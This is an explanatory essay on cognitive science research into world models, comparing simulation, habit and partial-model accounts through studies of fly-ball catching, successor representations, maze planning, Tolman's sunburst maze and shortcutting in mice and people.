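Fink, Foo and Warren tested this in virtual reality, where they could make a ball rise and fall in ways no real ball would. According to Science 2.0's *How Do Outfielders Catch Fly Balls*, people moved forwards or backwards in response to the ball's elevation angle, and separately moved sideways to keep the ball at a constant bearing. Warren told Brown University (2010) that the finding went against popular theories that people have a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads.

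Later work has made this conclusion less secure. A fielder also has to judge whether a ball is within reach, and Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people do not base this judgment on the steady-growth rule. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes an argument by Chodosh and colleagues that good fielders do predict. In their account, a player like Willie Mays looks at the ball, works out where it will land, runs there at full speed and waits.

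The most direct challenge comes from Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, who made gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker in virtual reality. The steady-growth rule doesn't use the strength of gravity, so it should work equally well at any setting. Their predictive model instead estimates the time left from the ball's apparent size and movement, using stored values for gravity and the ball's real size. Early in the flight, someone who assumes normal gravity when it is 10 per cent weaker will think that a ball with 3.5 seconds left has only 3.15. The paths and timing of the 11 people whose data they analysed fitted this model well.

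This is good evidence that fielders use some knowledge of the physical world, but not that they simulate, because the model calculates its forecast with a formula instead of stepping through the ball's positions, and keeps correcting that forecast as the fielder runs.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the idea of consulting the world furthest. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that "the world is its own best model", since it is always up to date and leaves nothing out. One robot from Brooks's laboratory, Herbert, wandered around offices taking empty drink cans from desks. The part of its program that found cans steered the robot into position but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped turning, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Because Herbert did not predict what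 would happen next, a person could put a can in its hand and the arm would retract as if the robot had found the can itself.

Herbert succeeded because all the information it needed was in front of it. Another of the laboratory's robots, Toto, had to go to places it could not currently sense, so it built a map. Each time Toto detected a new landmark, a small unit in its program came to represent that place, and links joined the units for neighbouring places. To plan a route, the program spread a signal from the goal along these links. Although Brooks stressed that the map had no central store, it was still a cognitive map in Tolman's sense, and Brooks remarked that it resembled what researchers had found in the rat's hippocampus.

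### Conclusions that no engine could reach

Davis and colleagues argue that physics engines are the wrong theory of much everyday reasoning. An engine works out each state from a complete description of the one before. In their example, a traveller packs a shirt in a suitcase, locks it and checks it onto a flight. The airline loses the case, which turns up three days later in another city, battered but still locked. The traveller can be sure that the shirt is inside, even though nobody knows where the case went or who dropped it.

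Their other examples are similar. Anyone can tell that an eel will stay in a closed fish tank, but simulating the eel would require knowing how eels swim. A person going to buy a dining table knows, even before choosing one, that they won't be able to carry it home on a bicycle.

When information is incomplete, a simulation engine is usually run several times with the gaps filled at random, as in the block-tower model. Davis and Marcus, in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, think this works only when the range of possibilities is simple. Someone who sees a nut on a bolt knows that removing it will take more than half a turn and almost certainly fewer than fifty. A program that generated nuts and bolts separately at random would never produce a pair that fitted.

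A few random simulations can also miss rare dangers. Davis and Marcus imagine a person standing under a scaffold with a tool balanced precariously on it. Battaglia and colleagues estimated that people run three to seven simulations. If the tool had a one in a hundred chance of hitting the person, that many simulations would show no accident at least 93 per cent of the time, yet people do step out of the way.

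In other cases a simulation engine could give the answer, but only with a great deal of unnecessary work. A cyclist on a bumpy road knows that the water in a closed canteen will stay there, and does not need to know how it splashes. When someone shakes a closed box, every extra object inside makes a simulation take longer, while the rule that things stay in a closed container is as quick to apply to twenty objects as to one. An extreme case is predicting that the North Star will disappear from view when a person closes their eyes. An engine that followed the starlight in steps short enough to register an eyelid would need more than a billion billion of them. It could skip the empty space, but then most of the reasoning would go into deciding what to skip.

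Thought experiments like these show what would be hard for a physics engine, but not what people actually do. Davis and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kevin Smith and others. People watched a ball bounce around a table with obstacles and continually guessed which of two targets it would reach first. A noisy physics engine fitted most of their guesses. But when the layout meant the ball could only reach one target first, people gave the right answer much earlier than the model did. They seem to have worked it out from the layout instead of simulating the ball's path.

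Davis and colleagues also suspect that the engine succeeded partly because of the scenes chosen to test it. Battaglia and colleagues introduced their theory with stacks of dishes, overfilled grocery bags and branches that might not hold a child, but tested it mainly on rectangular blocks. Davis and colleagues doubt that anyone has built an engine that predicts when a bag will tear. This weakens the argument from generality, because real engines can answer a much narrower range of questions than people can.

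Supporters of simulation reply that a mental engine would take shortcuts too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes current research on what those shortcuts would be, which assumes that minds and engineers face similar limits of time and memory. It also reports that several researchers now favour hybrid theories, in which people combine simulation with rules or switch between them depending on context. For example, a person might simulate a wobbling stack of plates but use the container rule for the suitcase.

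A hybrid theory can handle all these examples, but only by accepting most of what the critics want. Davis and colleagues accept that people simulate, and think simulation works well for predictions over moderate times and distances when the person has full information and a good theory of the objects. They object more strongly to an engine that leaves parts of the scene unspecified. They argue that once a model can contain symbols for "not", "and" and "there exists", it becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary logic, and the evidence for simulation no longer supports it in particular.

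The suitcase example is a better argument against step-by-step simulation than against world models. The traveller knows that a shirt in a locked, undamaged suitcase will almost certainly stay inside, whatever the baggage handlers do. That knowledge is a small part of a transition function, although it describes the states very coarsely.

These examples don't favour habit either. Davis and colleagues expect systems that learn purely from experience to have as much trouble with the lost suitcase as engines do. They also describe an open cup of coffee on an unstable tower of blocks. A person can predict the mess by combining what they know about towers and liquids, but a system that has learned about each separately may not be able to do so.

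## The view that people build small, temporary models

Many researchers accept that people use world models but doubt that anyone keeps a complete one running. They think people save effort by storing or building only part of a model. People might skip the steps of a journey and remember only where it tends to lead, or they might represent a few objects and ignore the rest of the scene, as when someone carrying tea across a kitchen plans a way to the table without thinking about the toaster.

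### Storing where each place leads

*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the successor representation, a table of how often an animal can expect to visit each place from where it is now, with later visits counting for less.

The derivation starts from single steps. Let T be a table whose entry in row s and column s' gives the probability that the animal, behaving as it usually does, moves from s to s' in one step. T therefore combines the transition function with the animal's habits. Multiplying T by itself gives T², the probabilities of being in each place two steps later, and so on for longer journeys. If R lists the reward in each place, the animal gets R now, expects TR from the next step and T²R from the one after. With a discount γ for each step of delay, the values of all the places are

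$$V = R + \gamma TR + \gamma^2T^2R + \dots = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2T^2 + \dots)R = MR$$

M is the successor representation. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it counts the animal's current visit. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman note in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* that the infinite sum equals (I − γT)⁻¹, so a computer can calculate it with a single matrix inversion.

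An animal could learn M without this algebra, using a rule much like the one Sutton and Barto developed for rewards. After each move, the rule shifts the row for the place the animal just left towards a discounted copy of the row for the place it reached. When choosing, the animal only has to multiply each entry in a row by the reward at the corresponding place and add up the results. The drawback is memory, because a maze with 100 places needs a table of 10,000 entries.

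### Three learners in one maze

Suppose a rat has to choose between two doors. The left door opens into a left passage, which leads to room A and a reward of 10. The right door opens into a right passage, which leads to room B and a reward of 2. With γ at 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its full amount, so the left door is worth 8.1 and the right door 1.62.

A learner with cached values stores those two numbers for the doors. A learner with a successor representation stores a row for each place and, separately, the reward in each room. Its row for the left door has 1 for the door itself, 0.9 for the left passage, 0.81 for room A and 0 for everything on the right. A learner with the full transition function stores which place follows which, along with the rewards, and works out the doors' values when it has to choose. After enough practice, all three choose the left door.

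Now the experimenter swaps the rewards and carries the rat straight to each room, so it finds 2 in A and 10 in B without passing through a door. The cached values of the doors don't change. The successor learner multiplies its old row by the new rewards and gets 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 for the left door and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for the right, so it goes right on its first try.

Next, the experimenter restores the original maze, lets the rat practise again, and then swaps the passages, so that the left one leads to B and the right one to A. The rat starts inside each passage a few times and walks to the end, again without using the doors. The successor learner corrects its rows for the two passages. But its row for the left door still has 0.81 for room A, because the learner updates a place's row only after leaving that place.

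| Learner | Door values after the rewards swap | Door values after the passages swap |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Left 8.1, right 1.62: goes left, wrongly | Left 8.1, right 1.62: goes left, wrongly |
| Successor representation | Left 1.62, right 8.1: goes right | Left 8.1, right 1.62: goes left, wrongly |
| Full transition function | Left 1.62, right 8.1: goes right | Left 1.62, right 8.1: goes right |

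To recover from the second change, the successor learner needs new trips through the doors. If each trip closes half the gap, both doors are worth 4.86 after one trip through each. After two, the right door is worth 6.48 and the left 3.24. The learner with cached values recovers at the same pace. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) show that a successor learner can also repair its table without moving, by going back over remembered steps during a rest. If the rest is long enough, it then passes both tests.

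Russek and colleagues also found a subtler weakness, which comes from the habits built into T. Suppose a side door in the right passage leads to room C, which the rat has stopped visiting because it was always empty. The rat's row for the right door then has almost 0 for C. If the experimenter puts the rat in C with a reward of 20, a learner with the full transition function calculates that the right door is now worth 16.2. The successor learner still goes left, because its table reflects its habit of walking past C. In Russek and colleagues' simulation of a similar maze, even a learner that rebuilt its table from up-to-date knowledge of every step made this mistake.

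In a devaluation test, an animal that stops pressing the lever for a spoiled food has adjusted to a changed reward, and a successor representation is enough for that. A method that needs less computation may also be enough. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner that keeps separate cached values for food and water and weights them by its current hunger and thirst. If door A holds food and door B holds water, this learner switches to B as soon as it has eaten its fill, although it has no model of where either door leads. It would fail if the experimenter moved the food to B. Changing a passage is therefore a stricter test for a full transition function than changing a reward. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes experiments that tried both changes on people.

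There is some evidence that brains store predictions of this kind. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular place. If a cell's activity reflected how soon the animal could expect to reach that place, the cell should start firing early on a track that the animal always runs in the same direction, and its activity should not extend past a wall. Stachenfeld and colleagues point out that experimenters have observed the early firing, and that the areas in which place cells fire become distorted around barriers. The theory also fits the finding that people overestimate the distance between two towns on opposite sides of a state line. All these findings were known before the theory explained them. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, consider the overall evidence from behaviour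 and brains substantial, but say that nobody knows how people acquire the table.

A successor representation belongs with the middle view, even though it is neither small nor temporary, because it keeps only part of what a world model contains. It keeps the long-run destinations but discards the order of the steps.

### Leaving most of the scene out

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) proposed that people facing an unfamiliar scene decide which parts of it to think about, and plan with only those parts. They call this simplified version of the scene a construal, and their theory value-guided construal.

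In the theory, a scene consists of separate causes and effects, such as a sofa stopping anyone who walks into it. A construal includes some of these and omits the rest, which makes its transition function simpler than the real one. The person finds the best plan for the simplified scene but has to carry it out in the real one, where an omitted sofa still blocks the way. The value of a construal c is

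$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Here π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U is how well that plan works in the real scene, and |c| is the number of causes and effects in the construal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a maze has seven obstacles and its shortest route takes 12 moves. Each move subtracts one point, as does each obstacle included in a construal. A construal with all seven obstacles leads to the shortest route and scores −12 − 7 = −19. If only two obstacles affect the choice of route, a construal with just those two leads to the same route and scores −14. An empty construal loses no points for obstacles, but its plan runs into one and gets stuck, so it scores far worse than the others. Ho and colleagues assumed that people usually pick one of the better construals, and used this assumption to calculate how likely a person was to represent each obstacle.

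In a test of these predictions, 161 people steered a dot through 12 mazes online. Each maze had a cross of black walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles, and everything except the cross changed from one maze to the next. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The ratings tended to be high for obstacles that people should represent according to the theory, and low for the others. The same was true in a second experiment, where the obstacles disappeared at the first move, so people had to plan their route beforehand.

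To test whether people simply remember whatever lay close to their route, Ho and colleagues designed four more mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still affected which route was best. Afterwards, 78 people saw two obstacles in different positions and had to say which one had been in the maze. The theory predicted how often they were right and how confident they were.

Two control groups answered the same questions without having planned anything. One group saw the mazes only as patterns, for as long as the planners had studied them, while watching for a red dot. The other followed a trail of crumbs along the planners' routes. After Ho and colleagues accounted for both control groups' memories, the theory still helped to predict what the planners remembered.

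All these measures came after the planning or relied on people's reports about it. In another version, the obstacles were hidden, and before setting off, people had to reveal them one at a time by moving the mouse over them. The theory predicted which obstacles people inspected and for how long.

Ho and colleagues compared their predictions with ten alternatives, including two programs that searched through possible routes without simplifying the maze. When people rated how aware they were of each obstacle in the original mazes, its distance from the route mattered more than the theory's prediction. In the four special mazes and in the experiments with hidden obstacles, the theory's prediction mattered most. The evidence that people simplify is therefore strong, but what they notice also depends partly on where the obstacles are.

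*How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. It reanalysed two of these experiments and added a new one. People who were aware of one obstacle also tended to be aware of its neighbours, whether or not the neighbours mattered for the route. Blurring the predictions over an area of three squares improved them in all three datasets, as if attention were a spotlight that could not pick out single obstacles. In the new experiment, though, blurring did not improve the predictions for mazes whose important obstacles were all on one side.

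Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that people finished faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the ideal construal. This may be because mazes with the important obstacles on one side were easier to get through, which the theory does not take into account. Nearly everyone solved nearly every maze, so these experiments can't show whether a better construal leads to better plans.

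### The cost of choosing what to ignore

Ho and colleagues' program found the best construal by trying every possible one. Seven obstacles allow 128 construals, and 20 would allow more than a million. Ho and colleagues wanted to know whether people's construals came close to the ideal. They did not suggest that people try every construal, and left open how people might find theirs.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, argue that this gap is a serious problem. To find out exactly how much a simplification loses, a person has to know what would happen in the full scene. Working that out is the very job the simplification was supposed to avoid, so it would take less effort to include everything from the start. People could instead learn from experience what is safe to ignore, but Chen and colleagues think this learning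 would not carry over easily to new tasks.

Their own answer is that people do not choose a construal in advance. They build it during a single simulation, by alternating three operations:

- **Simulate.** The program starts with a mental sketch that contains only the dot, the goal and the central cross. It plans a route through this almost empty maze and takes one imagined step.
- **Look.** It checks the next square of the route in the actual picture.
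- **Encode.** If there is an obstacle on that square, the program adds it to the sketch and plans a new route from the current position. Obstacles that have not come up for a while may drop out of the sketch again.

In the kitchen, the person carrying tea would imagine walking to the table, find the dishwasher door in the way, and only then take it into account. They would never consider the toaster. Looking takes little effort because the scene stays in view and only things that are close together can collide, so the person needs to check only a small area at a time.

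Chen and colleagues tested the Just in Time model on the data from the maze experiments. For memory in the four special mazes, its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.95, compared with 0.93 for value-guided construal. The difference is very small, and the two models' predictions correlated with each other at 0.95. The experiments with hidden obstacles distinguished the models much better. For predictions of which obstacles people inspected, the Just in Time model's correlations were 0.88 in the original mazes and 0.95 in the special ones, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal.

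The models make the most clearly different predictions when an obstacle blocks one of two routes that look equally good. Under value-guided construal, people always include the obstacle, since a plan that ignored it might fail. If people instead build the construal as they go, they include the obstacle only if they happen to try the blocked route first.

This is also why the newer Just in Time model needs less memory. In 40 randomly generated mazes, it represented fewer obstacles on average than value-guided construal. Chen and colleagues scored each method by the length of its route, the amount of computation and the number of obstacles it stored, and varied the weight given to each. The Just in Time model scored best under most weightings. Value-guided construal scored best only when there was no penalty for computation and a small one for storage. Planning with every obstacle scored best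 when the penalty was large for computation and small for storage, so whether simplifying helps depends on how limited a person's memory is.

### Predicting where a ball will land

If people build construals in this way, they should do so when they predict events as well as when they plan. Chen and colleagues showed 220 people a picture of a ball hanging above an array of obstacles and asked where it would land. On a third of the trials, people then had to say, before seeing the ball fall, which of two positions an obstacle had been in.

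For this task, the model simulates the ball with a noisy physics engine. It starts by representing only the ball and the floor, then adds any obstacle that the simulated ball comes close to as it falls. The correlation between the model's predictions and how often people remembered each obstacle was 0.87, compared with 0.82 for a version of value-guided construal that Chen and colleagues adapted to physics. In this task too, the two models made very similar predictions.

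A second experiment, with 50 people, used scenes in which the two models' predictions differed. People said which of five buckets on the floor the ball would fall into. Some scenes had an obstacle that the ball was certain to hit but that didn't affect which bucket it fell into. Value-guided construal implies that people should ignore this obstacle, but anyone who imagines the ball's path has to take it into account. Other scenes had an obstacle that the ball would hit only about half the time but that would change the bucket if it did. People remembered the first kind of obstacle better. With the settings from the first experiment, the Just in Time model's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, while the correlation for value-guided construal was −0.65.

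This is the strongest result for the newer model, because the two theories made opposite predictions and Chen and colleagues did not refit either one. It also suggests that people simulate, because a person who went straight from the picture to a bucket would have no reason to remember an obstacle that did not affect the outcome.

Control experiments tested whether people remembered these obstacles just because their eyes passed over them. In one, some obstacles were only background, and the ball would pass through them. People remembered these less well than solid ones in the same positions, though the difference was clear only for obstacles early in the ball's path. In another, a teleporter moved the ball from its entrance to its exit. Swapping the two ends hardly changed the picture but sent the ball along a different path. People remembered 69 per cent of the obstacles that the ball would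 hit, and did no better than chance on the others.

All these scenes were still pictures with one moving object, which people knew about from the start, and only a few relevant obstacles. Chen and colleagues accept that a crowded street would need a more elaborate model. They also expect people to rely on stored knowledge in familiar places. Someone planning a walk through their home town, for example, may recall a few useful landmarks at once instead of discovering them one by one.

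### Common ground with the other two views

The Just in Time model is a version of the simulation view. It applies a transition function step by step, and for falling balls it uses the same kind of noisy engine that Battaglia and colleagues proposed for block towers. It differs from their model in how much of the scene the engine contains. This partly addresses the critics' complaint about wasted work, because objects that the imagined ball never approaches require almost no computation. It does not help with a shaken box, in which any object may hit any other, or with the lost suitcase, whose route nobody knows.

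The middle view also agrees with the critics of simulation on two points. The successor representation stores predictions in advance and corrects them through experience, so when a passage changes, it fails as a habit does. In the Just in Time model, people leave most of the information in the world and look it up when needed, much as Brooks recommended. But Brooks's can-collecting robot reacted only to what its sensors detected at that moment, whereas a person following an imagined ball looks at places the real ball has not yet reached.

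If people use construals, they should also make a kind of mistake that a complete but noisy physics engine would not. Someone who leaves an object out of their construal should predict as if it were not there, even when it is in plain view. The engine would include the object but represent its position or weight inaccurately.

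## Whether animals and people know routes they have never taken

An animal can't use cached values to find a path it has never walked. Tolman believed that rats have cognitive maps that let them work out new routes between places they know. His best-known evidence is a single experiment that later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce, and the better evidence supports a narrower claim.

### Switchboards and maps

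In a 1948 paper, Tolman compared two pictures of the rat's brain. In the first, which he attributed to Hull's school, the brain is a telephone switchboard that connects signals from the senses to the muscles, and learning strengthens some connections and weakens others. This was a fair description of Hull's view, since Hull had himself called the brain "a kind of automatic switchboard" five years earlier, as Delmore (2024) points out in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*. In Tolman's own picture, the brain is a map room. It turns incoming signals into a tentative map of routes and places, and this map determines what the rat does.

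Tolman also thought that maps differ in width. A strip map contains one path from the animal's position to the goal, like the knowledge of a visitor who has learned only one walk from the hotel to the station. A comprehensive map also covers the surrounding area. Either map is enough for the usual route, but a comprehensive map is more useful when that route is blocked or the starting point changes.

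Tolman listed four causes of narrow maps: brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too many repetitions of one path, and very strong hunger or frustration. The effect of repetition fits the finding that overtrained animals can fail the devaluation test.

His position therefore combines two separate claims, that rats learn a maze's layout even without a reward and that this knowledge is broad enough for them to find new routes.

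### Learning without a reward

Blodgett tested the first claim at Berkeley in 1929, using a maze of six units and giving each rat one run a day. One group of rats found food at the end of every run. A second group found food only from the seventh day on, and a third only from the third day. Without food, the rats kept entering blind alleys and seemed to learn little. The day after they first found food, their errors fell sharply. Blodgett used the term latent learning for what the rats had learned before they found food. Tolman and Honzik (1930) found the same sudden drop in a maze with 14 junctions, where one group found food only from the eleventh day on.

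The drop was too fast to come from the simplest kind of habit. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, which moves value back by one junction per run, the first of 14 turns would gain no value until the fourteenth run with food. A version of the rule that credits all the recent turns at once would work faster, but it would also credit the blind alleys the rat had just entered.

A defender of Hull could still argue that the unfed rats were rewarded at the end of the maze, because they got out of it there and later ate in their home cages. If leaving the maze is itself a reward, it could have strengthened the correct turns from the first day. The rats would then have had the right habits all along, but moved slowly until food gave them a reason to hurry.

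This objection does not apply to an experiment by Spence and Lippitt at the University of Iowa, where Spence ran a research programme sympathetic to Hull. Their maze was a simple Y, with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. For a week, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty made four runs a day, two to each side. After every run they went into a cage with other rats, so both arms led to the same mild reward, which could not have taught them to prefer either arm. Then the experimenters made half of the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first run after this change, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats went right more often than left.

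So rats learn what leads where without being rewarded for it, which a single cached value for each arm cannot explain. But these experiments changed only the rats' needs or the rewards, and a successor representation is enough to explain how the rats adjusted. The experiments also don't test whether rats know untried routes. Each rat in the Y-maze had already been down both arms 14 times. Tolman accepted that latent learning doesn't show how wide a map is, and he used a different maze to study that.

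### The sunburst maze

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, began with a stricter definition of "the rat expects food at this place". They took it to mean that when the usual path is blocked and others are available, the rat takes the one that points straight at the place. Hull could have agreed with the statement if it meant only that a hungry rat runs down the path it was trained on.

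Fifty-six female rats learned to cross a round table, go through a short alley, and then turn left, right and right again onto a long path to a food box. Each had made the whole trip five times by the night of the test. The experimenters then blocked the alley, removed the food box and the rest of the route, and added 18 new paths radiating from the table. Path 6 ended 10 centimetres from where the entrance to the food box had been.

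Of the 53 rats that settled on a path, 19 (36 per cent) ran to the end of path 6. Three others never settled on one. Six of the 18 paths were short, because the room was too small, and did not count. If the rats had spread evenly over the other 12, four or five would have taken each path. Nine took path 1, at the right-hand edge. Only 9 per cent took either of the two paths closest to the old alley, which rats following a habit should have chosen.

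An obvious objection is that the rats may simply have headed for a desk lamp, which stood 15 centimetres behind the food box and was the only light in the room. *Non Euclidean navigation*, a review of how people and animals find their way, distinguishes navigation from steering by whether the goal can be perceived. A rat running towards a lamp it can see is steering, like a fielder who keeps an eye on the ball.

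Tolman and colleagues had anticipated this. In training, the rats had faced the lamp head-on as they ran down the last stretch, whereas from path 6 it lay 50 degrees to one side. It lay at 40 degrees from path 5 and 60 degrees from path 7, so it should have looked much the same from those paths, yet only five rats chose either of them. The 34 rats that did not take the shortcut had probably not had enough practice to learn where the food was. The experimenters expected that a few more days of training would have led them to take it.

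### What happened when others tried it

In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) gathered 47 published experiments with the sunburst maze, including the original, from 13 studies of rats, squirrel monkeys and people. They calculated how many subjects would take each path by chance, then sorted the experiments by the kind of path taken most often, provided that was more often than expected by chance.

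| Preferred path | Share of the 47 experiments |
|---|---|
| Next to the trained path | 32% |
| No preference | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| Some other, unremarkable path | 13% |
| At the outer edge | 6% |
| Determined by a light or similar cue | 6% |

The 17 per cent represents eight experiments, a generous count because it includes ties between the shortcut and another path. One of the eight used only four rats, all blind. In another, by Harley, the shortcut was next to the trained path, and a second group of rats did not favour it. In virtual versions of the maze, moving the light drew many people away from the shortcut. None of the six studies published in the 20 years after the original study found the effect.

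More practice did not help either. Ritchie, one of the original three experimenters, gave rats 20 full runs instead of five and then started them from the opposite side of the table. Most took an outermost path, on the side of the room where the food had been. Tolman concluded that the rats' map showed the right side of the room but not the exact spot. But Ritchie also found that the rats' choice depended on an illuminated wall, and that without it they had no preference.

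The most telling result comes from a circular version built by Gentry and colleagues, in which the trained alley at first led away from the food. At the test, one path ran straight to where the food had been, with a light beside it. Most of the rats took the paths on either side of the old alley, which led directly away from both the light and the food's former location. Harley likewise reported that more than 90 per cent of 126 rats chose one of the two arms next to the trained one. The rats seem to have acted out of habit, taking the paths closest to the one they had learned, but the layout must also contribute, since even untrained rats tend to choose these paths.

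Duvelle and Grieves list many oddities in the first experiment that might explain why it worked. A choice counted only if the rat ran to the very end of a path, which took three and a half minutes on average, after the rat had tried several others. Eight rats first chose one of the short paths, and the experimenters recorded their second choices instead. All the rats had just spent 18 days in a different maze, and they came from strains bred for being good or bad at it. The 19 that took the shortcut were split almost evenly between the two kinds of strain. The experimenters turned the table after each rat but left the paths where they were, so a rat could have followed the smell of earlier rats.

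None of this settles the matter, because close copies of the apparatus and the training still produced no shortcuts. The lamp doesn't settle it either, because rats almost never ran to it when later experimenters moved it. But Tolman and colleagues didn't move theirs, so nobody can rule out that their rats ran to it.

Failing this test does not show that rats have no map, because the test changes nearly everything at once. A rat that finds its route gone, the food box missing and a fan of unfamiliar paths in front of it may be too frightened or too curious to look for food. In one replication, 53 per cent of the rats never chose a path. Muir and Taube recorded from neurons that signal which way a rat's head is pointing. These stayed aligned to within one degree on average between training and test, which suggests that the rats kept their sense of direction, yet the four rats took the shortcut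 on only one of 16 tests. In one of the virtual versions, groups of people who seldom took the shortcut could still point to the goal as well as the group that took it most. Behaviour in this maze is therefore a poor guide to what an animal knows, and Duvelle and Grieves say that their result counts against the maze and not against cognitive maps in general.

### Simpler ways to find a shortcut

An animal that takes an apparently new route may not have a map. In 1996 the biologist Andrew Bennett set out three other explanations that an experimenter has to exclude first. The animal may have taken the route before, which is very hard to check in the wild. It may recognise a familiar landmark from a new angle and walk towards it. Or it may use path integration, which means keeping a running tally of how far and in which direction it has moved.

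In 1986 James Gould reported that honeybees flew straight from one feeding site to another by a route they had never used. Other researchers could repeat this only when landmarks at one site were visible from the other, which supports the second explanation. Emil Menzel's chimpanzees watched someone hide food around a field and later collected it by short routes of their own, but they too may have relied on landmarks, walking from one familiar sight to the next. Bennett found no study of any species that excluded all three explanations, and proposed that biologists give up the term "cognitive map".

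That goes too far, at least on the definition used here, because path integration can supply the contents of a map. A tally that only tells an animal the way home from where it stands is not stored knowledge of places. But suppose the animal remembers the tally for two places, A and B, each measured from its home, H. It can then find the way from B to A by subtraction:

$$\overrightarrow{BA} = \overrightarrow{HA} - \overrightarrow{HB}$$

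If A is 70 centimetres forward and 30 to the left of the door, and B is 60 forward and 20 to the right, then A lies 10 forward and 50 to the left of B, about 51 centimetres away. An animal that can work this out knows how two places are related without ever having gone from one to the other. Its map has no information about what lies between them, so it could find shortcuts across an open floor but wouldn't know if a wall was in the way.

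### Mice with no landmarks

Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*. Eight mice searched a round arena 120 centimetres across for food hidden in one of 100 holes. The mice always entered by the same door, the arena had no landmarks, and the experimenters washed and turned the floor between runs. The mice first learned to find food at A, then at B after the experimenters moved it there. On the last run, neither place had food.

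Five of the eight went to B, found nothing and went on to A. Two went to A first and then B, and one returned from B to the door before going to A. All eight evidently remembered both places, although A had held no food for days.

Only two of the five mice took a route they had never run in either direction. While learning B, the other three had sometimes looked in at A first and then run directly to B, so they had already covered the same ground in the opposite direction. Plain habit would still not explain their run from B to A, because a cached value for going from A to B doesn't help in going back. But five mice, or two, is a small basis for a general claim.

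In a control experiment, eight more mice learned both places and then started their last run from the opposite side of the arena. They ran to where B would have been if the arena had turned with them, and from there to where A would have been. They cannot have been following smells or hidden landmarks, so this is good evidence that they had stored distances and directions from the door.

It also shows how limited the mice's knowledge was. Their map depended on which door they came in by, which a cognitive map should not. When Xu and colleagues trained other mice from a different door each time, with pictures on the walls to guide them, the mice never learned where the food was, possibly because the pictures were not striking enough. Xu and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold in natural surroundings, where landmarks are better and more is at stake. One of the journal's reviewers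 called the evidence for a cognitive map conclusive. It is convincing for a bare map of remembered distances and directions, but it does not establish a comprehensive map in Tolman's sense.

### Escapes and detours

Rats in the sunburst maze took a long time to choose a path, a weakness that experimenters can avoid by frightening the animals. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice spent about ten minutes exploring an arena of raised platforms and runways with a shelter. Then a sudden noise and a looming shape frightened them. The straight runway towards the shelter was a dead end, and in 82 per cent of 61 escapes the mice took one of two side routes instead. They left the platform in about two and a half seconds, heading for a side route from the start. When the experimenters opened the straight runway to other mice, those mice took it in 60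 per cent of escapes.

This is quick latent learning about a layout, but it is weaker evidence about untried routes, since the mice had been free to walk all the runways beforehand. The 12 mice also made about five escapes each, so they could have used what they learned in earlier escapes to choose later routes. Their choices also depended on how long each route was and how far it turned away from the shelter, which an animal could weigh with a simple rule.

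Other escape experiments put an obstacle between the mouse and the shelter. Mice learn to run first to the obstacle's edge and then to the shelter. In 2021 Shamash and colleagues took the obstacle away and found that mice often still ran to where the edge had been, and that they had memorised this subgoal as a place rather than as a movement such as "run forward and left". *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* then tested where mice have to be to use this memory. The starting points depended on the layout of the arena, whereas mice that had learned only a movement might make it from anywhere, or from wherever it had worked before.

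These mice know something about places, but they also run a needless detour across an open floor, which an animal that consulted a complete and up-to-date map would not do. The middle view explains this combination best. A mouse that has stored a useful stopping point does not have to work out the route again while something is chasing it, but it takes an unnecessary detour when the obstacle disappears.

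In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) had rats, people and three kinds of learning program try to reach a hidden goal while the barriers in the way kept changing. Rats and people took very similar paths. Both behaved more like the program with a successor representation than like those that used cached values or planned with a full transition function, although people's paths also had some features of planning. This fits the idea that animals find new routes without working out every step, but being the best match among three candidates doesn't prove that brains store a successor representation.

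### People in impossible mazes

People can answer questions and explore virtual worlds, so researchers can study what form their spatial knowledge takes. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) let people explore an unfamiliar virtual maze freely, then sent them to various targets, sometimes with the usual way blocked. The routes and detours people took most often were ones they had not travelled while learning. This is hard to explain if people remember only the routes they have practised, and it is the most direct evidence in this section that people can know a route they have never taken. However, some of the paths that made up these routes were familiar, and combining familiar paths in a new order is easier than crossing ground one has never seen.

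To find some route, a person would need to know only which places connect to which. But when two routes passed through the same number of places, people typically chose the shorter one, so they must also have had some idea of distance. Chrastil and Warren propose a labelled graph, which is a network with a rough length for each path and a rough angle at each junction. Unlike on an ordinary map, these lengths and angles don't have to be consistent with one another.

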